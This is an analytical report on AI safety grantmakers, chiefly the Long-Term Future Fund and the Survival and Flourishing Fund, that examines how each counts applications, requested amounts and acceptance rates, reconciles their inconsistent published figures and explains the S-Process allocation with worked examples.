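# Application volumes, requested amounts and acceptance rates at AI safety grantmakers

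## What the published figures count

A handful of philanthropic and government funders pay for much of the work on AI safety, meaning research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these funders invite applications. Applicants describe a project and request a sum, which the funder may grant in full, in part or not at all. To judge a fund, or their own chances with it, people need to know how many applications it received, how much money applicants requested and how much of that they got. Funders publish some of these figures but seldom all of them. They also count different things as an "application", which may be a 300-word note at one funder and a full proposal with a budget at another.

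### The funders

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small, early grants, many of them to individual researchers. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement. The fund closed in August 2026. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a new full-time team and has promised to publish its first quarterly report before the end of 2026.

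The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds for wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators, called Recommenders, each estimate the value of giving every applicant one more dollar, and a procedure named the S-Process turns those estimates into an allocation. SFF publishes the recommendations but holds no fund itself, so other bodies send the money.

Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, and older documents use that name. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his foundation, Good Ventures. It issues requests for proposals, public calls for applications on stated subjects.

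The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. AISI shares the cost with partners including other governments' agencies, charities, and AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

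There are also smaller calls. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, runs the AI Safety Fund, which requests proposals on topics such as biosecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. In the summer of 2026, Oliver Habryka, an LTFF fund manager, launched *Lightcone Commons*, a platform where several funders review the same applications and split the cost of projects they like.

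### From submission to payment

No funder uses every stage described here, and the order varies. An application begins either as a finished proposal or as an expression of interest, a short statement that the funder uses to decide whether to invite a full proposal. For its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a call for technical AI safety research, Open Philanthropy asked for expressions of interest of 300 words. It allowed several submissions per person and encouraged people to submit even if they might turn the money down, because the call was partly an experiment to measure demand for funding. A count of expressions of interest can far exceed the number of people with a worked-out project.

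Counts also depend on how a funder schedules applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps its form open all year and moves anything that arrives after a deadline into the next round, so a round's submissions may include some that are months old. The Long-Term Future Fund took applications continuously for a period, then returned to a round with a deadline in early 2025, so its counts from before and after the change cover different stretches of time.

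Eligibility rules also affect the figures, because people who see that they do not qualify never apply. SFF can recommend money to an independent researcher only if a fiscal sponsor (an established charity that receives and administers the money) backs the project. It can recommend for-profit companies without further conditions in only four countries (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). It guarantees consideration in a round only to applicants who have won one of its fast early awards, called Speculation Grants. An independent researcher with a weak proposal and no sponsor would have added one rejection to LTFF's figures but would probably never have appeared in SFF's.

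A fund may then reject an application after a quick first look, usually because it is out of scope or plainly too weak. Funds differ on whether they include these desk rejections in their statistics. LTFF's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an acceptance rate of 50.0% without desk rejections and 37.4% with them.

Funders differ in what they count as full review, so a phrase such as "applications reviewed" could mean anything from a skim to judgment by expert reviewers and a moderation board. AISI assessed every submission to the Alignment Project's first round and drew up a shortlist. Its staff then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. At SFF, Recommenders must skim every application with a guaranteed place, but nobody has to evaluate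 all of them in depth. Open Philanthropy expected to decide on small requests from the written material and a short video call, and to talk for longer with people requesting more money.

Approved applicants rarely get the exact sum they requested. According to Bergal and colleagues, an LTFF manager commonly compared the request with about 70% of what the person could earn in industry and adjusted it if the gap was large, more readily down than up. Some SFF awards are Matching Pledges, which the donor pays only to the extent that the recipient raises money from others. The money for an approved grant can also come from another funder. In its call for AI governance work, Open Philanthropy told applicants that they might be funded by Good Ventures or by any of more than 20 other philanthropists.

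Some applications are neither accepted nor rejected. An applicant may withdraw, perhaps because another funder has already supported the project. A funder may also refer an application to another funder, as LTFF did with two grants, worth about half a million dollars together, in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover. Open Philanthropy answered some expressions of interest with "revise and resubmit" and kept its form open for three more months so that those applicants could try again, which may turn one project into two submissions.

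Grantmakers have recently begun to refer applications to each other routinely. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers report that they copied almost all applications into Lightcone Commons where the applicants had agreed. They may also pass promising ones to the Transformative AI Fund, including some they decide not to fund. Lightcone Commons has also imported live applications from two other platforms, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. One fund can therefore record a project as rejected while another records it as funded, and adding up the funders' submissions will count that project more than once.

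Payment is the last step, and it can fail or be delayed. Open Philanthropy made its awards conditional on legal checks. Background checks on companies that SFF recommends can take one to three months. LTFF recommended $13.0 million in its sixteen-month period and paid out $12.16 million. When money ran short in 2023, LTFF put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants above its funding bar, the lowest expected value at which it would make a grant.

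### Two ratios and an invented round

The two ratios that matter most have simple definitions:

Acceptance rate = applications approved ÷ applications received

Funded share of requests = money granted ÷ money requested in the same round

An acceptance rate, whether by number of applications or by dollars, depends on the stage at which its numerator and denominator are counted. In a hypothetical round, a fund receives 200 applications and desk-rejects 40 as out of scope. Another ten applicants withdraw before a decision, leaving 150 for the fund to decide on. It approves 50, but five of those fall through before payment, so it pays 45. Every applicant requests $100,000, and every award is $80,000.

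| What the fund counts | Acceptance rate | Funded share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all submissions | 50/200 = 25% | $4.0m/$20m = 20% |
| Approved, out of submissions in scope | 50/160 = 31% | $4.0m/$16m = 25% |
| Approved, out of submissions in scope and not withdrawn | 50/150 = 33% | $4.0m/$15m = 27% |
| Paid, out of all submissions | 45/200 = 22.5% | $3.6m/$20m = 18% |

The fund could accurately publish any of the four percentages in the middle column as its acceptance rate. The highest is almost 1.5 times the lowest, though the fund's behaviour is the same in every row. If a fund publishes both of the first two rates, readers can also calculate the share of submissions it rejects at the desk. Here that share is 1 − 25/31.25 (using the unrounded second rate), or 20%, which matches the 40 out-of-scope submissions among the 200.

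A two-stage process widens the range of possible acceptance rates much further. Suppose the 200 submissions were 300-word expressions of interest, and the fund invited 75 full proposals and approved the same 50. Its acceptance rate is 67% if it counts full proposals and 25% if it counts expressions of interest. Both are correct, but the 25% rate is more useful to a researcher who has not yet submitted an expression of interest.

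A fund that divides its approvals by all the applications it has received counts pending applications as rejections. LTFF's median response time in the period Bergal and colleagues covered was 29 days, so many of the applications that arrived in the final month would still have been pending when the month ended. The error grows when application volume is rising, because the newest months then make up a larger share of the total. Dividing by applications decided avoids the problem, provided the fund says it did so.

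The funded share equals the acceptance rate multiplied by the ratio of the average grant to the average request. In the first row of the table, that is 25% × 0.8 = 20%. The funded share and the acceptance rate can differ widely when large and small requests have different acceptance rates. If the 50 successful applicants had asked for only $40,000 each and received all of it, while the total requested stayed at $20 million, the acceptance rate would still be 25% but the funded share would fall to 10%. A donor therefore cannot work out from the acceptance rate alone how much money applicants went without.

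The share of requested money that is funded is also an imperfect measure, because funders partly influence how much applicants request. AISI's staff worked on budgets with shortlisted applicants, so the total requested at the first stage may differ from the total in the full proposals. Dividing the amount granted by the first-stage total would count any cuts applicants made to their own budgets as refusals by the funder.

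### What each funder publishes

LTFF's payout report gives the number of grants paid, the amounts recommended and paid, and both acceptance rates. It gives only monthly averages for applications, so readers have to estimate the number received over the sixteen months. It does not give the total amount applicants requested.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) names the organisations it recommends and publishes the total for each round, but not the number of applications. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, which go back to 2019, list most of these totals beside SFF's advance estimates. The main 2024 round, for example, came to $19.86 million, against an estimate of $5 million to $15 million. This comparison shows how much donors gave relative to what was planned, not the share of requested money that was funded. The total for the second half of 2023 also includes $9.62 million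 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme, so adding up totals across funders would count that money twice.

Open Philanthropy announced that it planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on its 2025 technical call, a figure that is neither the amount requested nor the amount granted. Coefficient Giving lists many individual grants on its fund pages, but readers cannot determine the outcome of a particular call from these lists without knowing which grants came from it.

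AISI publishes the number of submissions to the Alignment Project, the size of the shortlist and the list of awards. The £27 million in its announcement is the total funding available for alignment research, including money from partners who joined after the launch. AISI does not present it as the sum of the first round's grants.

In the table, a tick means the funder gives the figure for a whole round or reporting period in the official documents described above, and a cross means it does not. Further numbers that staff at some funders have given in forum comments and emails do not count.

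| Funder | Submissions | Shortlist | Awards | Money requested | Money granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| UK AI Security Institute | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |

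## Applications and acceptance rates at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) never published a continuous series of application counts. Readers have to assemble one from three payout reports, a 2021 fundraising post and totals that fund managers gave when answering questions or, in one case, when resigning. The managers' totals are less reliable than the payout reports. One manager pulled the 2023 numbers quickly from the fund's database and would not commit to the exact figures.

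The table lists the figures in date order. An asterisk marks a number calculated from the fund's counts or averages, and a dash means the fund gave no figure. Some periods overlap, so adding up the rows would count many applications twice.

| Period | Applications | Grants | Money | Rate, all applications | Rate without desk rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 round | 91 | 13 | $0.88m | 14%* | – |
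| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3m | 16%* | – |
| Early 2021 round | 129 | 20–30 expected | $1.5m–$2m expected | 16–23%* | 21–31%* |
| July–December 2021 | about 210* | 34 | $2.08m | – | 54% |
| January 2022–April 2023 | about 1,190* | 327 paid | $12.16m | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| March 2022–March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1m | 30%* | – |
| 2023 | about 911 | 196 | – | 22%* | – |
| May 2023–March 2024 | 825 | 159 approved, 141 paid | $5.36m | 19.3% | 23.7% |

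### From fixed rounds to rolling applications

Until 2021, LTFF held three grant rounds a year. In 2020 it received 211 applications and funded 34, according to Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021 and gave these counts when she stepped down in 2023.

Soon after taking over, Bergal published a fundraising appeal, *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (abergal, 2021), while the managers were still deciding a grant round. LTFF had received 129 applications, 42% more than in April 2019, the last round she thought comparable. It had desk-rejected 33 and was evaluating the other 96. From preliminary evaluations, Bergal guessed that 20 to 30 would get funding. The table's percentages for that round are therefore forecasts from a fundraising appeal.

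Later in 2021 the fund replaced the rounds with rolling applications. LTFF received an average of about 18 applications a month in 2020, 35 in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. Bergal thought the change let the fund find good projects that other funders never saw, but also made the fund slower and less reliable. Most managers worked on LTFF for three to ten hours a week alongside another job, and they now had to track a separate deadline for every applicant. The mean response time over the fund's whole history was 54 days, against a median of 29, evidently because a few applications waited a very long time. Bergal called the mean very unstable.

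*December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, gives an acceptance rate of 54% for July to December 2021, excluding desk rejections, the highest LTFF ever reported. It does not give the number of applications behind that rate, but a rough check suggests that the number was small. The fund made 34 grants in that half-year, referred two projects to private funders, and approved three more that the applicants then withdrew, so it made at most 39 positive decisions. If those were 54% of the applications that weren't desk-rejected, there were only about 72 such applications. But at 35 a month, LTFF received about 210 applications in those six months. Both figures can be right only if it desk-rejected about two-thirds of them, compared with about a quarter in the spring.

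A more likely explanation is that the 54% covers only part of the half-year's applications. The report describes its grants as the fund's "2021 Q4 grant cycle", and many people who applied late in the year would have heard back in 2022. The report doesn't contain enough information to settle this, so the table is not good evidence that LTFF's acceptance rate jumped from under 20% to over 50% within a year. If the fund accepted 34 of about 210 applications, its acceptance rate was 16%, the same as in 2020.

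### How many applications the fund rejected at the desk

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the fund's acceptance rate for January 2022 to April 2023 as 50.0% excluding desk rejections and 37.4% including them. These rates imply that the fund desk-rejected 1 − 37.4/50.0 = 25.2% of applications. Rounding in the published rates could change this figure by only about 0.2 percentage points. The share was similar in the early 2021 round, when the fund desk-rejected 33 of 129 applications (26%).

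According to one fund manager, the applications that LTFF desk-rejected mostly had nothing to do with improving the long-term future, such as those for animal shelters, global poverty projects and criminal justice reform. He was speaking from general knowledge, since he did not handle desk rejections himself, and he knew of no formal policy. He advised prospective applicants to treat desk rejections as mostly irrelevant to their own chances.

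### Two counts that cannot both be right

The 37.4% acceptance rate is hard to reconcile with the fund's other figures. LTFF paid 327 grants in the 16 months. If it approved exactly that many, it must have received about 874 applications (327 ÷ 0.374). But Bergal counted 878 applications and 263 grants from March 2022 to March 2023, a period entirely within the 16 months. That would leave 64 grants and minus four applications for the remaining three or four months.

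The 874 figure, unlike the 878, is inconsistent with the rest of the evidence. Twelve months averaging 69 applications and four averaging 90 make about 1,190 for the whole period, and another manager wrote that the fund evaluated more than 1,000 applications in those 16 months. The same averages give 870 to 890 applications for a twelve-month stretch starting in March or April 2022, very close to the 878. If Bergal meant thirteen full months, the averages give 960, a looser but still reasonable fit.

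Some grants that LTFF approved surely went unpaid, but probably not as many as a 37.4% acceptance rate implies. That rate would mean about 445 approvals out of 1,190, nearly 120 more than the number of payments. The fund's recommendations exceeded its payments by roughly $840,000, so the extra approvals would have averaged around $7,000 each, compared with about $37,000 for the grants LTFF paid.

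More likely, the fund left some applications out of the denominator, perhaps those that were pending, on hold or withdrawn. At 90 applications a month and a mean wait of 54 days, roughly 160 would have been waiting at any time in early 2023. Projects that the fund put on hold that year would add to that number. One person who applied at the end of April 2023 had heard nothing four months later, and the fund's staff apologised for missing the emails.

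That could account for perhaps half of the 316 missing applications, and less if the fund's count included the backlog it carried over from 2021. Withdrawals might account for some of the rest. Still, the gap is hard to reconcile with the manager's claim that LTFF evaluated more than 1,000 applications. The fund has never explained the gap, and the published numbers are not enough to resolve it.

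Dividing grants by applications received gives an acceptance rate of 30% (263 of 878) for the year to March 2023 and 27% (327 of 1,190) for the full 16 months. An applicant to LTFF in that period therefore had a chance of funding closer to 30% than to the official 37.4%.

### May 2023 to March 2024

The fund's next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), gives counts as well as percentages. LTFF approved 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%. It desk-rejected 153 applications (18.5%) and approved 23.7% of the remaining 672. By the time of the report it had paid 141 of the approved grants, so 17.1% of applications had led to a payment. It had recommended $6.29 million and paid $5.36 million.

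The acceptance rate fell from 37.4% in the previous report to 19.3%, but part of that fall probably comes from a change in what the fund counted. The 825 applications average 75 a month, close to the 76 a month implied by a manager's total of about 911 for calendar 2023, so the 825 seems to include nearly everything LTFF received. On a comparable basis, the share of applications that led to a payment fell from about 27% to 17%, a drop of almost two-fifths, compared with nearly half for the reported rates. Fund managers attributed the lower rate to more spam and to a higher funding bar, itself mostly a result of the fund's shortage of money.

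The manager's 2023 total of 196 funded applications out of 911 can be used to check this reading. If 90 applications a month arrived from January to April, about 550 arrived from May to December. At the later report's rate of 19.3%, LTFF would have funded about 106 of those. The other 90 grants would have gone to the 360 people who applied in the first four months, a rate of 25%. This falls between the rate for the whole 16 months and the rate that followed, as expected if the fund was already getting stricter at the start of the year. The three sources therefore appear compatible, although the check assumes steady arrivals within each period and ignores delays.

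LTFF's managers set a funding bar and funded whatever cleared it, as far as the money allowed, instead of aiming for a particular acceptance rate. The rate therefore depended on who applied and on how the managers settled disagreements. By default, one manager evaluated an application and the chair then reviewed it. When managers disagreed, Zhang and colleagues explain, the fund leaned towards a grant if one of them was very excited and the rest were neutral, so it approved more applications than it would have if it had required consensus. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites and other infrastructure for people entering AI safety, received $99,330 after a disagreement that went to a vote. The primary evaluator strongly supported the grant, but two other managers who studied it closely doubted that it met the bar.

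LTFF's public grants database omits some of the grants in these totals because some grantees asked the fund not to publish a report on them. In the earlier period, 52 of 327 grantees did so, and they received $1.41 million in total. In the later period, 13 of 141 did. Estimating the acceptance rate for 2022 and early 2023 from the public database would therefore miss about one grant in six.

### The odds for a serious applicant

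The 2023 totals give an acceptance rate of 22%. The manager who provided them said the real success rate should be "significantly rosier", citing withdrawn applications, referrals to other funders and clearly irrelevant proposals, such as one from a homeless shelter.

Of the factors measurable from the published figures, irrelevant applications affect the acceptance rate most. If 18.5% of applications in 2023 were desk-rejected, as in the report that covers most of that year, excluding them would leave about 742 applications and an acceptance rate of 26% (196 of 742). With the older desk-rejection share of 25%, the rate would be 29%.

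The manager said he had counted withdrawn applications in the denominator of the acceptance rate but not in the numerator, which lowers the rate. He was replying to a reader who had objected that withdrawals should make the rate look better than it was. That would be true if the fund had excluded withdrawn applications and the weaker applicants were the ones who withdrew. The manager thought a common reason to withdraw was that another funder had already paid for the project, and his weak guess was that people who withdrew would have been more likely than average to get a grant. LTFF has not said how many applications were withdrawn, so their effect is hard to judge. If they made up 5% of all applications in 2023, removing them would raise the acceptance rate from 26% to about 28%.

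While Zhang was evaluating a one-year stipend for a biosecurity researcher, the researcher won funding from another funder for most of the year. LTFF paid the remaining $17,000, and the application still counts as a success in its figures.

Referrals to other funders probably change the acceptance rate very little. LTFF reported two in the second half of 2021, two in the next 16 months and "at least 2" in the 11 months after that. But a project that the fund did not pay for may still have convinced its managers, as two did in 2021. According to Bergal and colleagues, the fund recommended the alignment researcher John Wentworth to a private funder because his open-ended research grant might have included work that a charity could not pay for. It also referred Peter Hartree, who wanted money for independent study, because the public benefit of such study is hard to prove.

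On this evidence, a relevant and complete application in 2023 had perhaps a 26–30% chance of being funded. That average covers applicants in very different positions, including some seeking renewals. LTFF gave Logan Smith, who built language-model tools for alignment research, a $40,000 stipend every six months for two years, and it made several grants to Alexander Turner, another alignment researcher, between 2020 and 2023. Applicants whom the managers already know and rate highly presumably have much better odds than strangers, whose odds would then be below the average. The fund's figures don't separate renewals from first applications, so outsiders can't tell how far below.

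LTFF's acceptance rates also cover applications outside AI safety. The fund supported work on the long-term future in general, and its grantees included a campaign for approval voting in American cities, a prediction-market start-up, and a study of which islands might survive a nuclear winter. In 2023, a reader asked how grants broke down by cause and what fraction of applications outside AI and biosecurity succeeded. The fund manager who replied had no good breakdown and did not know the fraction. The acceptance rate for AI safety applications could therefore have been higher or lower than the published rate.

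### The last years of the fund

The Long-Term Future Fund does not seem to have published a payout report for any period after March 2024. It ran a round with a deadline of 15 February 2025 and promised decisions by the end of March, but it does not appear to have published how many people applied. Its website once had a section on the last 1,000 applications, which would have covered a little over a year at 75 a month. Granted AI's *Long-Term Future Fund grants*, a listing on a commercial grant-search site, preserves the heading "Stats for the last 1000 applications received" but no figures.

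LTFF made at most about 250 grants in its final 28 months, after its last report. That is about nine a month, compared with 13 a month in the period that Zhang and colleagues cover. The estimate starts from EA Funds' lifetime count of more than 820 LTFF grants. The fund made 536 of those in 2020, in the second half of 2021 and between January 2022 and March 2024. It made another 13 in April 2019 and expected to make 20 or more in early 2021. That leaves about 250, some of which must date from other rounds before 2020. If EA Funds took its total from the public database, which omits private grants, the maximum would be more than 300. The fund seems to have slowed down, though the total does not show whether fewer people applied or the managers approved a smaller share.

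The managers' decision to close the fund had little to do with a lack of applicants. In the announcement on behalf of the Long-Term Future Fund, Caleb Parikh, its last head, wrote that other grantmakers had built large programmes for small grants in the same areas, and that he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable. Some of the grants that most excited him, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy, also created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. Over time he found himself adjusting what he would consider to suit the charity. Such a change can reduce the number of unusual grants without adding to recorded rejections, if applicants learn early that the fund is unlikely to take their projects.

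Of the roughly $3.7 million remaining, the managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, much of it to be distributed through the Lightcone Commons platform. They gave the other $0.9 million or so to the new Transformative AI Fund as a seed grant. Because open applications are spread across several funders, calculating a meaningful acceptance rate for LTFF's final group of applicants will require tracking individual projects.

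### The Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026, going by the date of the launch post listed on the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page. The new fund takes applications at any time. EA Funds' own *Transformative AI Fund* page lists a typical grant range of $10,000 to $150,000. The upper figure is about four times LTFF's average grant of $38,000 in its last reported period, so the new fund may approve fewer projects for the same money.

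The fund had published no application counts by early October 2026. In the launch post, EA Funds declined to promise response times until it was confident it could meet them, and left concrete metrics to a future quarterly report. The fund also plans to include private grants in its aggregated reports, which would remove one source of undercounting, but to keep them off the public database.

The Transformative AI Fund's figures will not simply continue LTFF's, because the new fund considers biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they overlap with AI, whereas LTFF funded biosecurity work on its own merits. If the same people kept applying, the new fund would reject more of them as out of scope, even if it judged AI projects exactly as LTFF had. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can, which advises people on where to donate, also treats the Transformative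 AI Fund as a new fund with a different scope and team, and no longer thinks its evaluation of LTFF can guide a decision about the successor.

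## Applications and grants at the Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes neither an acceptance rate nor the application counts needed to calculate one. An EA Forum post, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), encouraged people to apply, saying that SFF had "a relatively high acceptance rate", but gave no figure. The best evidence comes from people who have evaluated applications for SFF, and from a forum comment by the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the organisation that runs the process.

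### From application to recommendation

Applicants fill in one online form, which also serves as their request for a Speculation Grant. About 40 people, called Speculators, can approve these early grants, each from a separate budget, typically $400,000. Their budgets totalled about $20 million in February 2025, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025). A Speculator can approve a request within a week or wait until 14 days after the round's deadline to see who else has applied. For the 2026 main round, the deadline was 22 April and the last approval date was 6 May. Anyone who wins a Speculation Grant after the last approval date gets a guaranteed place in the following round.

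Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has been a Recommender in four rounds, explains in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024) that an application needed at least $10,000 in Speculation Grants to enter the 2024 round automatically. Of the 71 organisations on the 2024 list that had won Speculation Grants, 21 had received exactly $10,000. One of them, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, later received a recommendation of $522,000, so its early grant probably served mainly to get it into the round.

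Speculators have a reason to choose carefully. After each round, SFF tops up their budgets according to how highly the Recommenders rated their grants:

Top-up = value of the grant × (total set aside for top-ups ÷ value of all Speculation Grants)

SFF measures value against the best dollar in the round, which counts as $1. In its example, a Speculator with $200,000 grants $50,000 to an institute. The grant is worth $33,000 by the Recommenders' estimates, and Jaan Tallinn, the donor, has set aside three times the total value of the grants. The Speculator therefore gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 for the next round. If the Recommenders had thought the grant worthless, the Speculator would have had $150,000. Speculators do best by admitting applications they expect the Recommenders to like, so the share of admitted applications that receive a recommendation should rise.

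In both 2024 and 2025, twelve Recommenders then evaluated applications: six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, which focuses on preventing AI from concentrating power, and three on the Fairness Track, which focuses on using AI to help the disempowered. Recommenders on any track can evaluate any application with a guaranteed place. They can also "whitelist" an application that did not win a Speculation Grant.

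Recommenders have little time for each application. SFF asks them for about 30 hours of work, and in 2026 it required them to form opinions on at least 50 proposals. One 2026 Recommender complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* of being told to spend one hour scoring 150 to 200 applications from 0 to 4, or 18 to 24 seconds on each. Mowshowitz read most of the 2024 applications only once and looked at selected links.

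Each Recommender estimates the value of giving each applicant more money, producing a curve for each applicant. The software then has the Recommenders take turns giving $1,000 to the applicant with the highest remaining value on their own curves. Money that others have already given counts, so an applicant becomes less attractive as it receives more.

A small invented round shows the effect. Recommenders A and B have $2,000 each to give to three applicants, X, Y and Z, and they value each dollar as follows:

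| | X, first $1,000 | X, second $1,000 | Y, first $1,000 | Y, second $1,000 | Z, first $1,000 | Z, second $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommender B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A goes first and gives $1,000 to X. B would also have given X its first $1,000, but values a second $1,000 for X at only 0.4, so B gives $1,000 to Z. A then gives $1,000 to Y, which A values at 0.8, compared with 0.6 for more to X. B gives Z another $1,000, which B values at 0.5, compared with 0.4 for more to X. Z ends up with $2,000, although A thinks it worthless, while X gets $1,000, although it is the favourite of both. If A and B had averaged their values and spent the $4,000 together, X would have received $2,000 and Y and Z $1,000 each.

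SFF says it designed the process to fund projects that at least one Recommender is excited about. A simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender," which uses the average of everyone's curves, accounted for only about a tenth of the money in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists many grants that depended on a few enthusiasts. Freedom Track Recommenders were responsible for $1,561,000 of the $1,607,000 recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got a recommendation of $667,000 even though at least two Recommenders publicly disowned it. A process that required broad agreement would presumably have approved fewer projects.

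Tallinn decides how much money each Recommender controls by drawing similar curves for the Recommenders, and he can adjust the final amounts. SFF then subtracts any Speculation Grant the applicant has already received. An applicant with a $50,000 Speculation Grant and a $120,000 recommendation gets another $70,000. If the recommendation is $30,000, the applicant keeps the $50,000 and gets nothing more.

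### What "over 95%" refers to

According to SFF's 2026 call, over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. The share is high because applications normally reach evaluation by receiving one. Recommenders whitelisted most of the rest.

The statement gives no information about applicants who asked for a Speculation Grant and didn't get one. If Recommenders evaluated 120 applications and 116 of them had Speculation Grants, the share with grants would be 97% however many people had applied. Those 116 grants would mean a 48% success rate among 240 applicants, but only 12% among 1,000.

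Granted AI, a commercial grant-search site, has told its readers that the grant is "awarded automatically to over 95% of applicants". This is wrong, probably because the site ran two of SFF's sentences together. The form automatically submits a request for the grant, but a Speculator may ignore it. Mowshowitz, who is also a Speculator, calls this step a strong quality filter.

Some projects that won recommendations had bypassed the filter. In 2024, nine of the 80 recommended projects had no Speculation Grant, so 89% had one. In 2025, the share was 93% (82 of 88). These figures don't contradict SFF's, because they cover only applications that won recommendations, and a Recommender who whitelists a project probably wants to fund it. Still, nine projects would be less than 5% of the 2024 round only if Recommenders evaluated more than 180 applications. Either the round was that large or the 95%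 figure holds for several rounds together but not for 2024.

Eight of the nine projects got money from the Fairness Track, and the ninth got $27,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. The eight received about $1.87 million of the track's $2.26 million, so most Fairness money in 2024 went to projects without Speculation Grants. In 2025, the track gave such projects only $5,000. One possible reason is that people who shared the track's outlook had become Speculators. By February 2025, the published list of Speculators included Irene Solaiman and Bálint Gyevnár, who both served as Fairness Recommenders that year.

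### How many applications the Recommenders saw

People involved in four of the rounds have given rough counts of applicants. The counts since 2024 all exclude those who did not get past the Speculators.

| Round | Applications put to Recommenders | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Less than half the 2024 number | Mowshowitz |
| 2024 | "Well over 100" | Mowshowitz |
| 2025 | About 120 | Head of SFC |
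| 2026 main round | About 200 | Head of SFC |

Mowshowitz compares 2024 with 2021 imprecisely, writing in one place that 2024 had more than twice as many applications and in another that it had several times more charities. Speculation Grants filtered the 2024 pool but were not part of the process in 2021, so the number of people applying to SFF probably grew faster than either phrase suggests.

The estimates for 2026 agree fairly well. The Recommender who criticised the process estimated 150 to 200 applications, and Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), put the number at more than 200 even after the filter. The head of SFC, replying to that critic, gave figures for both 2025 and 2026 while explaining why Recommenders had about 80 more proposals to skim than the year before. Because both figures come from the same person, the increase of about two-thirds is more trustworthy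 than a comparison of counts from different people.

SFF had doubled the amount it advertised, from $10–20 million in 2025 to $20–40 million, though the larger sum also covers three new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Recommenders also publicised the round. Shapira (2026), who hosts a show about the risk of AI catastrophe, urged his readers in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* to apply as soon as possible. No one has measured how many applications the larger sum or the publicity brought in.

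The length of SFF's application form deters some applicants, which would lower any submission total that SFF might publish. The 2026 critic called the form exceptionally long and thought it stopped some promising projects from applying, although a commenter used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health found it easy by comparison. The head of SFC replied that a shorter form would attract more low-effort submissions, which would take attention away from the serious ones.

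### Recommendations as a share of applications

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists 80 recommendations. Mowshowitz's "well over 100" implies that at least 100 applications had Speculation Grants, and at least nine did not, so SFF received at least 109 applications and recommended at most 73% of them (80/109). Among applications with Speculation Grants, the maximum rate is 71%. The true rates were probably well below these limits, since "well over 100" could easily mean 130 or 150. SFF also notes that its lists contain "most" of the final recommendations, so late additions could raise the limits slightly.

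There is no equivalent minimum for 2024. SFF recommended 20% of applicants if 400 people applied and 10% if 800 did, and nothing SFF or its Recommenders have published rules out either total.

The 2025 round allows an estimate for applicants who reached the Recommenders. An analysis on the EA Forum, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), counted 89 recommended organisations, while the announcement lists 88 recommendations, two pairs of which went to different projects at the same organisation. SFF warns that it may add or change entries later, which could explain the difference. Dividing 88 by about 120 proposals gives 73%. But the rate falls if success means something more than appearing on the list:

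| What counts as success in 2025 | Projects | Share of about 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Any recommendation | 88 | 73% |
| A recommendation, for a project with a Speculation Grant | 82 | 68% |
| A recommendation larger than the Speculation Grant, if any | 78 | 65% |
| As above, with some of the new money free of matching conditions | 66 | 55% |

Ten listed projects got nothing new from the round because their Speculation Grants were at least as large as the amounts recommended. Another 12 would get new money only if they raised money from other donors. These percentages could be off by several points because the head of SFC gave only an approximate number of proposals. It also isn't clear whether the 120 includes whitelisted applications.

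At the other extreme, nearly every proposal that reached the Recommenders had already received money through a Speculation Grant. If those grants count as successes, the success rate of evaluated applications is the "over 95%" that SFF quotes.

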